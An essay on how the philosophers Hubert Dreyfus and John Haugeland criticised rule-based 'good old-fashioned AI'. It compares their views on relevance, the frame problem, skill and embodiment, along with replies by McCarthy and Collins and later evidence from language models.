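# John Haugeland and Hubert Dreyfus on artificial intelligence: where their critiques agree and differ

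## Who were Dreyfus and Haugeland, and what kind of AI did they criticise?

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) and John Haugeland (1945–2010) were American philosophers who criticised the first large research programme in artificial intelligence (AI), which tried to build a thinking machine by giving a computer symbols and rules for manipulating them. Haugeland named that programme "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", or GOFAI, in 1985. Both men drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), who held that people understand the world first by dealing with it and only later by forming theories about it. Dreyfus mentored Haugeland at the University of California, Berkeley, and they agreed about most of what was wrong with GOFAI, but less about what the body and the world contribute to intelligence and what a machine would need to understand anything.

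### Dreyfus at MIT and RAND

Dreyfus came to AI through his students. In the early 1960s he was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, the students told him that the computer had made those theories obsolete. Marvin Minsky's AI laboratory, also at MIT, was supposedly on the way to a machine that could know and perceive. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in California. RAND then hired Dreyfus to evaluate the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. Newell and Simon objected vigorously to his evaluation, but RAND released it in December 1965, before Dreyfus had tenure.

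Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, began by comparing the field's forecasts with its results. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. But the chess program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw lost in October 1960, in 35 moves, to a ten-year-old novice. One authority had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but the proof dated back to Pappus, around 300 AD. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a usable translator. In each case, Dreyfus saw an early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. His title compares AI to alchemy,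 whose real early successes, according to *Vale Hubert Dreyfus* (2017), hid the fact that the whole enterprise was misdirected.

Dreyfus's positive claim was narrower than the paper's tone suggested. He held that people rely on three ways of handling information that no program of the time could reproduce: a marginal awareness of things outside the focus of attention, the ability to tell the essential from the accidental, and a tolerance for ambiguity. He sorted intelligent activity into four types and allowed that computers could be programmed for two of them. The other two would require computers "of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain. So from the start he was criticising the programmed digital computer, and he left open the possibility that other kinds of machine could succeed.

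MIT's AI researchers reacted badly to this. Seymour Papert, who ran the laboratory with Minsky, replied in a memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). He criticised the argument that a computer-controlled arm could hardly move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert wrote that engineers routinely settle such questions, and that the reflections of Heidegger and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty "simply cannot be relevant" to them. Papert had a point about ping-pong, but Dreyfus's survey of chess and translation programs didn't use Heidegger, and an engineer could check it line by line.

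Dreyfus moved to Berkeley in 1968 and taught there for almost half a century. His 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* made him internationally known as a critic of AI. He revised it in 1979, and again in 1992 under the title *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

### Haugeland at Berkeley and after

According to the University of Chicago's *John Haugeland, scholar and former philosophy department chair, 1945-2010* (2010), Haugeland took a physics degree at Harvey Mudd College in 1966, spent two years with the Peace Corps in Tonga, and earned a doctorate in philosophy at Berkeley in 1976. He taught at the University of Pittsburgh from 1974 to 1999 and then moved to Chicago.

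Hans Sluga formally supervised Haugeland's dissertation, "Truth and Understanding", according to the biography by Haugeland's Spanish-language publisher (Herder, *John Haugeland*). Several accounts nevertheless call Haugeland Dreyfus's doctoral student. Kraatz (2017), in *Giving a Damn*, a review of a volume of essays on Haugeland, puts him in the first generation of Dreyfus's doctoral candidates, and Closer To Truth's *Hubert Dreyfus* lists him among Dreyfus's students. These accounts have some basis. William Blattner, who wrote a doctorate under Haugeland, calls Dreyfus the "de facto doctoral advisor" (Blattner, in *In Memoriam, John Haugeland, 1945-2010*) and recalls the two of them at the Asilomar meetings, a regular gathering of Heidegger scholars that Dreyfus helped to inspire.

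Haugeland first became known for explaining the views of AI's proponents, whereas Dreyfus had begun with a polemic against them. In 1981 Haugeland edited *Mind Design*, an anthology that included Newell, Simon and Minsky as well as their critics. His 1985 book, *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, introduced the term GOFAI and attributed two claims to it: that people deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, and that this reasonable thinking amounts to automatic manipulation of symbols inside the head.

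### How GOFAI works

*Semantic engines*, Haugeland's (1981) introduction to *Mind Design*, gives a compact account of the machinery behind this kind of AI, starting from games. A formal system is a game in which players move tokens according to rules, and specifying the tokens, the starting position and the legal moves is enough to define one. In peg solitaire, for example, the player jumps a peg over its neighbour into an empty hole and removes the peg it jumped. Nothing outside the game affects it. The colour of the pegs makes no difference, every peg is definitely either in a hole or out of it, and a player can check any move in a finite number of steps.

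A formal system also does not depend on what its tokens are made of. Haugeland described a second game, played with 33 dominoes and two baskets, that looks nothing like peg solitaire. But each of its positions and moves corresponds to one in solitaire, so the two are formally the same game. This is why GOFAI researchers could study intelligence without studying brains. If thinking is a formal system, either neurons or transistors could implement it.

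The next step is to automate the game. A computer, on Haugeland's definition, is a device that moves the tokens of a formal system by itself, according to the rules. Where the rules permit many moves, the device also needs a way to choose. A chess player typically has 30 to 35 legal moves, and looking ahead through a whole game of forty moves a side would mean about 10<sup>120</sup> possibilities. Programmers therefore supply heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out the moves worth considering. (Outside chess, picking out what matters grew into the relevance problem, on which both critics concentrated their fire.)

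So far the tokens mean nothing. The last step gives them an interpretation, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose a machine keeps a list of strings and has one rule: if the list contains a string of the form X → Y, and also contains X, add Y. The list starts like this:

R → W
R

The machine adds W just by comparing shapes. What stands before the arrow in the first line matches the second line, so the machine copies out what stands after the arrow. Now let R stand for "it is raining", W for "the street is wet" and the arrow for "if … then". The same mechanical step is now an inference. If it is true that rain makes the street wet, and true that it is raining, the new line is also true, and the same holds whatever R and W stand for. Logicians call such a rule truth-preserving. Many rules are not. A machine could also add X whenever it found X → Y and Y, but it would then conclude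 from a wet street that it was raining, even if somebody had just washed a car. The designer therefore has to pick rules that suit the interpretation. The machine can then run on shape alone, and in Haugeland's phrase the semantics "will take care of itself".

What makes one interpretation the right one? Haugeland imagined finding a machine that prints strings like this:

= 5 = 1 ÷

That is gibberish if the marks have their usual meanings, but it may be in code. One way of reassigning the meanings turns it into 9 ÷ 9 = 8 and makes the machine's other outputs false too, while another turns it into 1 + 1 = 2 and makes the others true. The meanings of the fifteen marks can be shuffled in more than a trillion ways, and nearly all of them produce rubbish, so if an interpretation makes the outputs consistently true, there is strong reason to think it is correct.

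Arithmetic is the easy case because only truth matters there, whereas a true reply in conversation may still make no sense. If someone asks for the capital of Illinois, "Chicago" is false but makes some sense as an answer, while "2 + 7 = 9" is true but makes none. The outputs of a machine meant to be generally intelligent therefore have to make sense given what came before and what is going on around it. Haugeland admitted that no philosopher had a satisfactory account of what making sense is, and he thought this was one of the deepest problems the approach faced.

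A machine that meets the condition is a "semantic engine", a term Haugeland took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. GOFAI rested on the hypothesis that people are semantic engines too. This hypothesis was attractive partly because it removed an old problem. Explaining thinking as rule-following had seemed to require a little person in the head who understood and applied the rules, and whose own thinking then needed explaining. A computer applies rules without any such person inside it. In 1981 Haugeland still considered the hypothesis open and wrote that the results were "just not in yet".

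Newell and Simon proposed the same idea in their "physical symbol system hypothesis", which Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* as a statement of the field's basic belief. According to the hypothesis, anything that shows general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a symbol-manipulating system, and any such system of sufficient size can be organised to show general intelligence. Not everyone in the field accepted the first part as a claim about people. Newell and Simon wanted to model human thought, whereas Minsky, as Brey points out, claimed only to be finding out what intelligence in general requires. Dreyfus's critique and Haugeland's definition cover both approaches.

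Not everything called AI was symbolic AI. In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was already training "perceptrons", simple networks of artificial neurons that learned to sort patterns without a programmer's rules for sorting them. By 1970 symbolic AI had almost entirely displaced this approach, though it later revived. The Dreyfus brothers remark that Haugeland's own history of the field does not even mention Rosenblatt. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Costas Pagondiotis asks Haugeland about the term GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"). Haugeland replies that the approach had dominated AI, cognitive psychology and even linguistics for about a quarter of a century, and that its hold was already slipping when he named it, which is why he called it "old-fashioned".

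### What both took from Heidegger

Both critics thought the ideas behind GOFAI were much older than the computer. Haugeland's essay opens with Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning is "but reckoning". The Dreyfus brothers add Descartes, who thought that all understanding consists of combining simple inner representations (states that stand for things in the world), and Leibniz, who hoped for an alphabet of human thoughts. In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger criticised the starting point of this tradition, complaining that philosophers had concentrated on facts in the world and overlooked the world itself, meaning the everyday setting in which people act.

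Heidegger's best-known illustration is a hammer. A carpenter at work normally attends to the roof, and does not observe the hammer or entertain beliefs about its weight. The hammer is what it is because of its place among nails, boards and houses, and because people build things for a living. Heidegger called things encountered in this way equipment, and English translators describe them as "ready-to-hand". If the handle cracks, the carpenter stops to look and sees a "present-at-hand" object, one with properties such as being wooden, heavy and split. Heidegger did not think this second way of seeing the hammer was false, but he thought it depended on the first, since people can pick out and describe objects only because they already know their way around the things they use.

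"Being-in-the-world" is his name for that prior involvement. The "in" is closer to the one in "in business" or "in love" than to the one in "water in a glass". The idea is a problem for any AI project that starts with a store of facts about objects and tries to build practical understanding from them. In the University of California Academic Senate's *Hubert Dreyfus*, Sluga, who became Dreyfus's colleague, sums up Dreyfus's reading as the view that knowing how comes before knowing that, and therefore the body has priority over the mind. Haugeland told Pagondiotis much the same. He held that knowing how to knit, ride a bicycle or eat with a knife and fork is not a matter of holding beliefs, and he counted himself among a minority, "inspired by Bert Dreyfus", who deny that people are essentially thinking things.

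Dreyfus and Haugeland read different parts of Heidegger's *Being and Time* most closely. Dreyfus's 1991 commentary deals mainly with the first division, on everyday activity. Haugeland came to think that the second division, on conscience, guilt and taking over one's own life, explains how that everyday activity is possible. Blattner, in an essay that Kraatz discusses, calls this Haugeland's breakthrough. Haugeland also found in the second division a basis for his interest in "giving a damn", that is, in whether anything matters to the one who acts.

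### Where their work met

- **1976:** Haugeland completes the Berkeley doctorate, with Sluga as supervisor and Dreyfus as mentor.
- **1978:** The two publish a joint paper, Dreyfus and Haugeland (1978), in *Husserl and Heidegger*. They propose reading *Being and Time* as a systematic critique of Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher. Dreyfus later found support for the idea in Heidegger's posthumously published lectures.
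- **1981:** Haugeland includes Dreyfus's "From Micro-Worlds to Knowledge Representation: AI at an Impasse" in *Mind Design*.
- **1995:** Baumgartner and Payr (1995), in *Speaking Minds*, interview both men among twenty cognitive scientists. Dreyfus's chapter has the title "Cognitivism Abandoned", and Haugeland's "Farewell to GOFAI?", with a question mark.
- **1996:** Haugeland reviews *What Computers Still Can't Do* in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*; the bibliography at Philosophie.ch gives the review ten pages.

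## Why did both think that rule-based AI would fail?

Haugeland and Dreyfus both argued that a machine that reasons from stored facts has no good way to determine which ones matter in a given situation. This is the relevance problem. They also thought that much of what people know is skill, which does not consist of facts.

### The box in the pen

The sentence comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, who published it in 1960. In the original, which *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) reproduces, a boy called Little John is looking for his toy box, and the text continues, "The box was in the pen." Most other languages have different words for a play pen and a fountain pen, so a translation program has to choose between them. Bar-Hillel held that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose correctly,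 because the choice takes encyclopaedic knowledge. According to *Advances in the Logical Representation of Lexical Semantics* (2013), he called the idea of supplying that knowledge "utterly chimerical".

Haugeland told Pagondiotis that a human translator knows a typical box won't fit inside a fountain pen. A program can store the sizes of boxes and pens, but it will also store what they are made of, what they cost and who uses them, and nothing in the sentence shows that size is the relevant property. Suppose the program tries every combination of facts. It needs at least three that work together: how big a box is, how big a fountain pen is, and that nothing fits inside a thing smaller than itself. With 1,000 facts, there are about 166 million ways to pick three. With 10,000 facts, there are about 167 billion, so ten times as many facts make the search about a thousand times longer.

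Haugeland then added a sentence before it: "They never found the microfilm. The box was in the pen." Now the box may be tiny and the pen may be a fountain pen. The program's stored facts about typical boxes are still true, but they no longer settle which kind of pen is meant. The program also has to connect microfilm with very small containers. A whole conversation or short story would contain many more such connections. Haugeland called relevance the defining problem of GOFAI, and said that the results of a generation's work on it were "never better than dismal".

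Dreyfus had used nearly the same example 32 years earlier, but he drew a different conclusion from it. In a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in June 1974, he imagined the sentence "The book is in the pen" in a James Bond film, where the book might well be in the fountain pen. Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician who had evaluated AI for the British research council, blamed many of its failures on the explosion of combinations. Dreyfus thought this explanation too weak, because better heuristics might one day prune the combinations. He argued instead that the situation determines what the facts signify, and perhaps even what counts as a fact. In checkers, only the colour and position of the pieces matter, so a programmer can list the relevant facts beforehand. Nobody can do that for everyday language, because anything people know may help to disambiguate some sentence.

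The James Bond case does not quite establish the stronger point. A program could revise its estimate of the book's size and keep all its ordinary facts about pens, but it would first have to detect that it was dealing with a spy film.

### Frames for recognising frames

In 1973 Minsky proposed storing knowledge about situations in "frames". A frame describes a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. Its top level holds what is always true of such parties, and its lower levels have slots with default values, which the program uses until other information replaces them. Once the program has the right frame, it can ignore most of its stored knowledge.

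Dreyfus (1998), in *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, tried the idea on a story from Eugene Charniak's attempt to write a program that understood children's stories. Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Penny objects that Jack already has one and will make Janet take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, though grammar points to the old one. A birthday frame can include the fact that the presents are for Jack, but to interpret "it" the program also needs the fact that people don't want two of the same thing. It is hard to say where the programmer should put that fact, because it isn't especially about birthdays, household objects or gifts. It also doesn't hold for dollar bills, marbles or cookies, and these exceptions have exceptions of their own, since somebody may already have too many marbles.

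The more general objection is that rule-based programs face a regress. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, pointed out that a system of frames "isn't in a situation", so it has to work out from its input which situation it is dealing with. To do that, it must identify the features that distinguish a birthday party from a funeral, for example. This requires another frame, which the program must also select. The University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) attributes a simpler version, about rules, to Wittgenstein. A rule for recognising plants mentions leaves and bark, so the program needs rules for recognising leaves and bark, and so on.

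The regress is a problem for programs that use frames to choose frames, but it does not rule out machines that recognise situations in some other way. A regress stops if some step needs no further rule, and computers do have such steps. John McCarthy, a founder of AI who in 1958 had proposed giving a robot its knowledge as sentences of mathematical logic, made this point about inference. In *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987), his notes for a review of Haugeland's 1985 book, he wrote that at some point "the logic must be built into the machinery". Similarly, a machine might recognise a birthday party by a trained response to the whole scene, without consulting a list of features. Dreyfus could have accepted that, because it is close to his own account of how people recognise situations.

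The frame problem is older than Minsky's frames and concerns change. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recounts that McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first raised it as a question about how to handle efficiently the facts that an action leaves unchanged. If a robot lifts the box out of the play pen, the box and the toys inside it move, but the box's colour and the date of Jack's birthday stay the same. Stating in logic what stays the same takes a separate sentence for nearly every pair of an action and a property it doesn't affect. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that comes to almost 100,000 sentences.

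Logicians have since found compact ways to state that nothing changes unless an action changes it. Dreyfus was asking a broader question about how anyone knows which facts are relevant to a case. Horse bettors usually consider the horse's age, past performance, jockey and competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just fought with the owner, and an experienced handicapper who hears of this will see that it matters.

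### Knowledge that is not a store of facts

Haugeland thought that GOFAI had a second, seemingly simpler problem. People make and read maps, operate machines and keep up intricate social practices, but GOFAI researchers treated the perception and action involved as mere input and output for the symbol system. In his view, they did so because nobody had any serious idea how to build perception and action. He judged this failure "ultimately more telling than the combinatorial explosion". The explosion might only mean that the search was too slow. But if mastering a vocabulary is a kind of skilful know-how, as he believed, then GOFAI had left out something that language, its researchers' favourite subject, depends on.

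Dreyfus applied the same thought to common sense. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggest that a child who plays with liquids and solids for several years may simply learn to recognise typical cases and respond to them. If so, the child has no theory of liquids for a programmer to write down. In the 1998 lecture Dreyfus spoke of 10,000 prototypes for water alone.

Dreyfus supported this with an account of how people acquire a skill. A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer reads 10, and an advanced beginner when the engine sounds strained. A competent driver picks out what matters, such as the state of the road on an exit ramp rather than the passengers' comfort. A proficient driver feels that the car is going too fast and then reasons out what to do. An expert responds without having to reason. In the 1970s and 1980s, the builders of "expert systems" interviewed specialists and turned their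 answers into rules. Dreyfus thought that this forced the specialists back to the first or second stage, so the program would never perform better than an advanced beginner.

That conclusion goes too far. Dreyfus himself counted MYCIN, which diagnosed blood diseases, as a success within its narrow field. Eight months before the lecture, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion by searching enormous numbers of moves. A machine can match experts without acquiring their skill the way they did. The argument is stronger outside such closed domains, where McCarthy agreed with much of it. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called expert systems "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for.

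### How much each of them claimed

Pagondiotis asked Haugeland whether any argument shows that GOFAI could not possibly solve the problem of storing and finding common-sense knowledge. Haugeland didn't know of one. He argued instead from the record. The symbol-manipulation approach had looked promising, then got stuck and collapsed, so he concluded that it was probably misguided, though better results could have proved him wrong.

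Dreyfus's position is harder to determine. In the 1974 letter he complained that Bernard Williams, in his review of *What Computers Can't Do*, had taken him to be offering a proof of impossibility despite his "explicit denial". Williams apologised, but doubted that Dreyfus had kept to the denial throughout the book. Haugeland, then a student at Berkeley, sided with Dreyfus in the exchange and described Dreyfus's position as "negative and conjectural".

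Dreyfus wavered in the same way in later texts. In 1988 he and his brother wrote that a theory of common-sense physics "just may be" impossible to find, and a few pages later that it is "simply false" to assume that there is a theory of every domain. In 2007 Dreyfus wrote that giving any role to representations "has so far proved to be a dead end", which describes past attempts, but he also wrote that "all representational states are part of the problem", which covers systems nobody has built yet. So he did claim more than Haugeland. He believed that philosophy had given reasons to expect the failures exactly where they occurred, though he never said that it had proved them inevitable.

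### McCarthy's replies

McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, granted that nobody had solved the common-sense problem, but added that "you need more than that fact to prove it unsolvable". He was right, and Haugeland would have agreed. McCarthy also made the complaint, fair in 1986, that the Dreyfus brothers' account of the child relied on an ability to recognise similar cases that they had not described.

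His positive proposal was non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new premise can cancel a conclusion, unlike in ordinary logic. McCarthy (1986), in *The rationalist approach to AI*, gave the example of rowing a boat across a river. Nobody can list all the conditions for this, because one can always invent another obstacle. But a program can assume there is no obstacle and drop the assumption if it learns of one.

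He even used Dreyfus's old idea that people tolerate ambiguity. Suppose a law forbids attempts to bribe a public official. Twenty years later, a defendant is found to have offered $5,000 to someone who seemed to be the Commissioner of Motor Vehicles, but whose commission the governor had never signed. It is unclear whether this was an attempt to bribe a public official. The programmer who enters the law need not foresee this question, because the program can treat the law as unambiguous until someone points out an ambiguity.

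In this example a defence lawyer exhibits the exception, but in the microfilm case the program must detect without help that the usual reading has become doubtful. Non-monotonic logic lets a program withdraw a conclusion once an exception is found, but does not specify where to look for exceptions. McCarthy knew that he needed more, and was working on a formal notion of context, in which *holds(p, c)* means that the proposition *p* is true in the context *c*, for instance in the Sherlock Holmes stories. But the program then has to choose *c*, which starts Dreyfus's regress again. In a later paper, reproduced on the SWI-Prolog website, McCarthy wrote that in everyday situations there is no prior limit on which facts are relevant. Dreyfus had said much the same in 1974, though McCarthy still expected logic to handle this.

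McCarthy was kinder to Haugeland. His *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* praised the book and called its treatment of the frame problem "reasonable". His main objection was that Haugeland treated AI as a branch of biology, concerned with how people think, when it is a branch of computer science, concerned with how a machine can achieve goals. This objection weakens the argument from skills, because a machine could do without the know-how that people may rely on. But it doesn't resolve the relevance problem, which any machine with a large store of general facts will face.

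He also complained that Haugeland had ignored mathematical logic, which might let a machine use information as people can, even when it came from someone long dead who had no idea what it would be good for. That would be a real advantage, but it also creates a problem, because a machine given a fact without any indication of its use has to work out later when to use it.

### What language models show

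Language models are neural networks that learn from text to predict and produce language. They deal with ambiguous words in a way that neither critic described. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) points to a mechanism called attention. When a model processes the word "pen", it computes a score for each earlier word. It then raises the number *e* to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that add up to one. If "microfilm" scored 2, "box" 1 and "the" 0, their weights would be 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The model mixes information from these words in those proportions, and it repeats this process many times with different scores.

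Training sets the numbers that produce the scores, so no programmer has to specify that size matters, and the model does not choose a frame before it starts. The number of combinations does not explode either, because a text of 1,000 words gives about half a million word pairs to score in each round, however much the model has learned about boxes. Shakeri concludes that attention can find the relevant features without an infinite regress of rules, and that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what engineers could achieve.

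*WiC is Not WSD* (2026) tested models on the broad senses of ambiguous words and gives results for each word. The larger of two Llama models scored 98 per cent on "bank" and 99 on "bow", but only 73 on "club". The smaller of two Mistral models scored 61, 56 and 54 on the same words, so size matters. *Inspicio* (2026), which sums up earlier studies, puts top models such as GPT-4o close to systems trained specially for the task, but behind expert human annotators. Even the strongest systems had trouble with rare and subtle senses. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably do better.

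The weakness on rare senses matters because the microfilm case depends on an unusual reading. But *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (2026) cites significant improvements on rare senses and in the use of wider context. Researchers have also taken up Haugeland's short story. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) describes an entry in a competition where systems predict how plausible people will find a given sense of a word in a short narrative.

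Bar-Hillel's claim about every imaginable program was therefore false. One method could not handle his example, the one in which programmers write down facts and rules and the machine searches through them. Haugeland and Dreyfus were right that this method would fail, but Dreyfus was wrong to suggest that the difficulty of programming context was the ultimate problem for AI. A language model runs on ordinary digital computers and follows rules at every step, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about things such as pens. McCarthy was right that the problem might be soluble, but he wrongly expected the solution to come from logic.

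In 1988, the Dreyfus brothers wondered whether the common-sense problem would return for neural networks. Any set of examples allows more than one generalisation, and they suspected that a network would generalise as people do only if it had human needs and emotions and a humanlike body. Networks have since learned to tell word senses apart in most cases from a very large amount of human writing alone.

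Keeping track of change has been harder. *ProRAC* (2025) sorts the mistakes that language models made when reasoning about actions into kinds that GOFAI researchers would have recognised. Some involve facts that an action leaves unchanged, which is the frame problem. Others involve an action's indirect effects or the conditions it requires. These mistakes show that learning from examples had not eliminated the frame problem. The best model tested, DeepSeek-V3, came out in December 2024, so the results don't show the limits of present systems.

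Haugeland's point about skills is harder to defend. He told Pagondiotis that language and skills such as perception and action depend on each other so closely that neither could be what it is without the other. A model that has learned only from text has never handled a box or a pen, but it can usually tell which kind of pen a writer means. Either he overestimated how closely language is tied to the other skills, or a machine can pick up enough of those skills from people's writing.

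## Does intelligence depend on the body, the world or both?

In 1996 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* ran a symposium on Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1996), with five reviews and a response. The reviewers included McCarthy, the sociologist Harry Collins and Haugeland, whose review was titled *Body and world* (1996). Its catalogue entry has no abstract, and later accounts of the debate discuss Collins's review instead, so secondary sources establish little about Haugeland's argument. But an essay he published the year before shows how he thought about the body and the world at that time, and it differs from Dreyfus's view in a way that matters for AI.

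### Dreyfus's argument from the body

Simon expected engineers to automate a flexible central nervous system long before they built equally flexible senses and limbs. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus asked what would happen to that forecast if the nervous system's work depended on the limbs. Computers were already good at logic, supposedly the highest human faculty, and bad at recognising patterns, which animals can also do.

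Dreyfus's argument starts from how people recognise things. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Someone who expects water but drinks milk is disoriented and tastes neither until they form the right expectation. In both cases, an expectation about the whole determines what the details are. Dreyfus thought a digital computer had to work in the opposite direction, from fixed details to the whole. Speech seemed to support this view, because people hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. The programs of the time could distinguish between 20 and 100 sound patterns but failed with more.

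Dreyfus, following Merleau-Ponty, argued that such expectations need a body. To feel that a cloth is silk, people have to move their hand in a certain way and be ready for a certain response. The expectation is a readiness to move, which nobody could write down as a separate rule. It also carries over from one part of the body to another. A person can recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or a glance, whereas a computer would need a description for each sense and a way of comparing them. Bodily needs also give people, directly or indirectly, their sense of what they are trying to do, and so of what matters.

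Dreyfus concluded that AI is possible only if someone can build an artificial agent with a body. As in 1965, he objected to the programmed digital computer, and he now extended the objection to a computer with wheels and mechanical arms. He assumed that such a computer can only apply explicit rules to fully specified data, so his objection didn't obviously cover neural networks.

For neural networks, Dreyfus relied on a suspicion he and his brother had voiced in 1988, that the networks would generalise as people do only if they had humanlike bodies. In *Intelligence without representation* (2002), he explained what the body would contribute. He suggested that people notice the same similarities because their brains share an innate structure, because their bodies determine what they meet early and often (things within reach, for instance), and because the same outcomes satisfy them.

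Dreyfus used Merleau-Ponty's term "maximal grip" for the body's tendency to improve its hold on a situation. This can bring satisfaction without the person having a goal in mind. Visitors to a gallery move back or forward until they see a picture best. An expert tennis player can feel a swing getting closer to or further from the right one without being able to say what the right one would be. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman had proposed a mechanism for this, in which experience shapes a landscape of brain states and brain activity moves toward its low points without needing a map, as a river does. Freeman's mechanism does not depend on living tissue, since a simulated network can also settle into low-energy states.

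The case for the body therefore rests on how people come to notice the same similarities. On this basis, Dreyfus predicted that a network with no front or back, no preferred way of moving and no emotional response to failure would almost certainly miss what is obvious to people, and so would look "hopelessly stupid".

### Haugeland's test for where a mind ends

Haugeland's essay *Mind embodied and embedded* (1995) begins with Descartes, who treated the mind as something that could exist with nothing else in the universe. Many later philosophers replied that mind and body depend on each other, but Haugeland thought this still left the two distinct. He proposed "intimacy", a commingling of mind, body and world that undermines their distinctness. He admitted that little in the essay was original, but it applies a definite test to the findings it gathers from other people.

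The test comes from systems analysis. A component is a part that interacts with the rest of a system only through interfaces, which are places where the interaction is simple and well defined. An amplifier and a loudspeaker, for example, meet at a pair of terminals, so anyone can replace the loudspeaker without understanding the amplifier. Sawing the amplifier in half creates a clean edge but no interface, because the cut goes through so many connections that neither half is any use alone. Haugeland thought that people overlook this difference when they assume that skin, because it is a conspicuous boundary, must also be the boundary that matters for intelligence.

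Haugeland applied the test to Simon's example of an ant crossing a beach. The ant takes a crooked path, and Simon concluded that the ant is simple and that the complexity lies in the beach. Haugeland replied that this division works only if ant and beach are separable. If the details of the surface guide the ant at every step, anyone who wants to understand the path has to treat ant and beach as one unit.

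The nerves between brain and hand are the more important case. If the brain sends short instructions, such as "type an A", and the fingers carry them out, then there is an interface between them, and a rational mind could in principle be fitted with other fingers. Haugeland suggested that the nerves instead carry a large volume of signals with no simple structure. In that case the test yields a single closely knit unit rather than a mind and a body with an interface between them. He did not extend this to everything under the skin: "I am staking no claim to the liver or intestines."

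This makes intimacy partly an empirical matter, since one can investigate how much passes along a nerve and in what form. That is an advantage over Dreyfus's argument, which relies heavily on descriptions of experience. But the test supports only a limited conclusion. Haugeland said that the right division depends on what one is trying to understand, so the ant and the beach are one unit for explaining the ant's path but presumably not for explaining its digestion. He also suggested that the human mind may be more intermingled with its body and world than any other, and that this is one of its advantages. This is a weaker claim than that nothing could be intelligent without such intermingling.

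Both men gave engineers a reason not to build the mind first and attach the body later, as Simon had hoped to. Dreyfus argued that the body supplies something the mind needs, and that a machine would need a body much like ours to find its way around our world. But Haugeland doubted that the mind was separate from the body, and intimacy as he defined it doesn't require a human shape. He also counted the world as part of intelligence, which he located in everything meaningful, including "the entire human world" as well as representations. Dreyfus had come close to this in 1972, when he wrote that people have what they need distributed around them and not packed away in a trunk. But he explained that arrangement by the needs and abilities of the people who live in it.

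### Collins's objection

Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied?*, thought that Dreyfus's arguments and predictions were valid but that his theory had three faults. First, Dreyfus did not scrutinize science and mathematics as he did everyday life, so he drew too sharp a line between formal knowledge, which suits computers, and other knowledge. Second, he overlooked how much users contribute to what a computer seems able to do. Third, in his claims about the body, he attributed to each individual what is true only of the group.

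Dreyfus had said that having knees that bend the right way helps one recognise a chair. In a passage reprinted in *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015), Collins answered with Wittgenstein's remark that we would not understand a talking lion. Lions would have no word for chairs as we know them, because lions generally don't sit on them. But a talking cub raised among people would learn to speak about chairs as they do "in spite of its funny legs". The language depends on the bodies of most of its speakers, but an individual speaker can have a different body.

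The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman called Madeleine, blind and severely disabled from birth, who spoke fluently. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat used her case to argue that a computer needs no humanlike body to be intelligent. Collins agreed with Lenat about the body, but thought computers would still fail because nobody could bring them up in a society. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and that these were the features that mattered.

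Collins later collected evidence. He reports in *The New Orthodoxy* (2008) that colour-blind people's answers to questions about colour were indistinguishable from those of people with normal vision, because they had spent their lives among people who talk about colour. After years of conversation with gravitational-wave physicists, Collins passed as one when other physicists questioned him. He called this ability to understand a practice through its language, without being able to carry it out, "interactional expertise".

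Selinger was not convinced, and in *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (2007), an exchange between Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, he challenged Collins to show how an entity without a body could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that he had not shown quite as much about the irrelevance of the body as he had thought, but maintained that the body Selinger's argument required was vestigial. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* (2008), Collins restated his own view that a machine would have to be embedded in "lived social life" before it could pass a well-designed Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person and has to tell them apart. He added that nobody knew how to embed a machine in this way.

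In the same reply he complained that Dreyfus said little about society. This is a little unfair, because the 1972 book takes up Heidegger's example of a car's direction signal, which means something only among other drivers and traffic regulations. But when Dreyfus explained why some things matter and others don't, he returned to the needs of the body.

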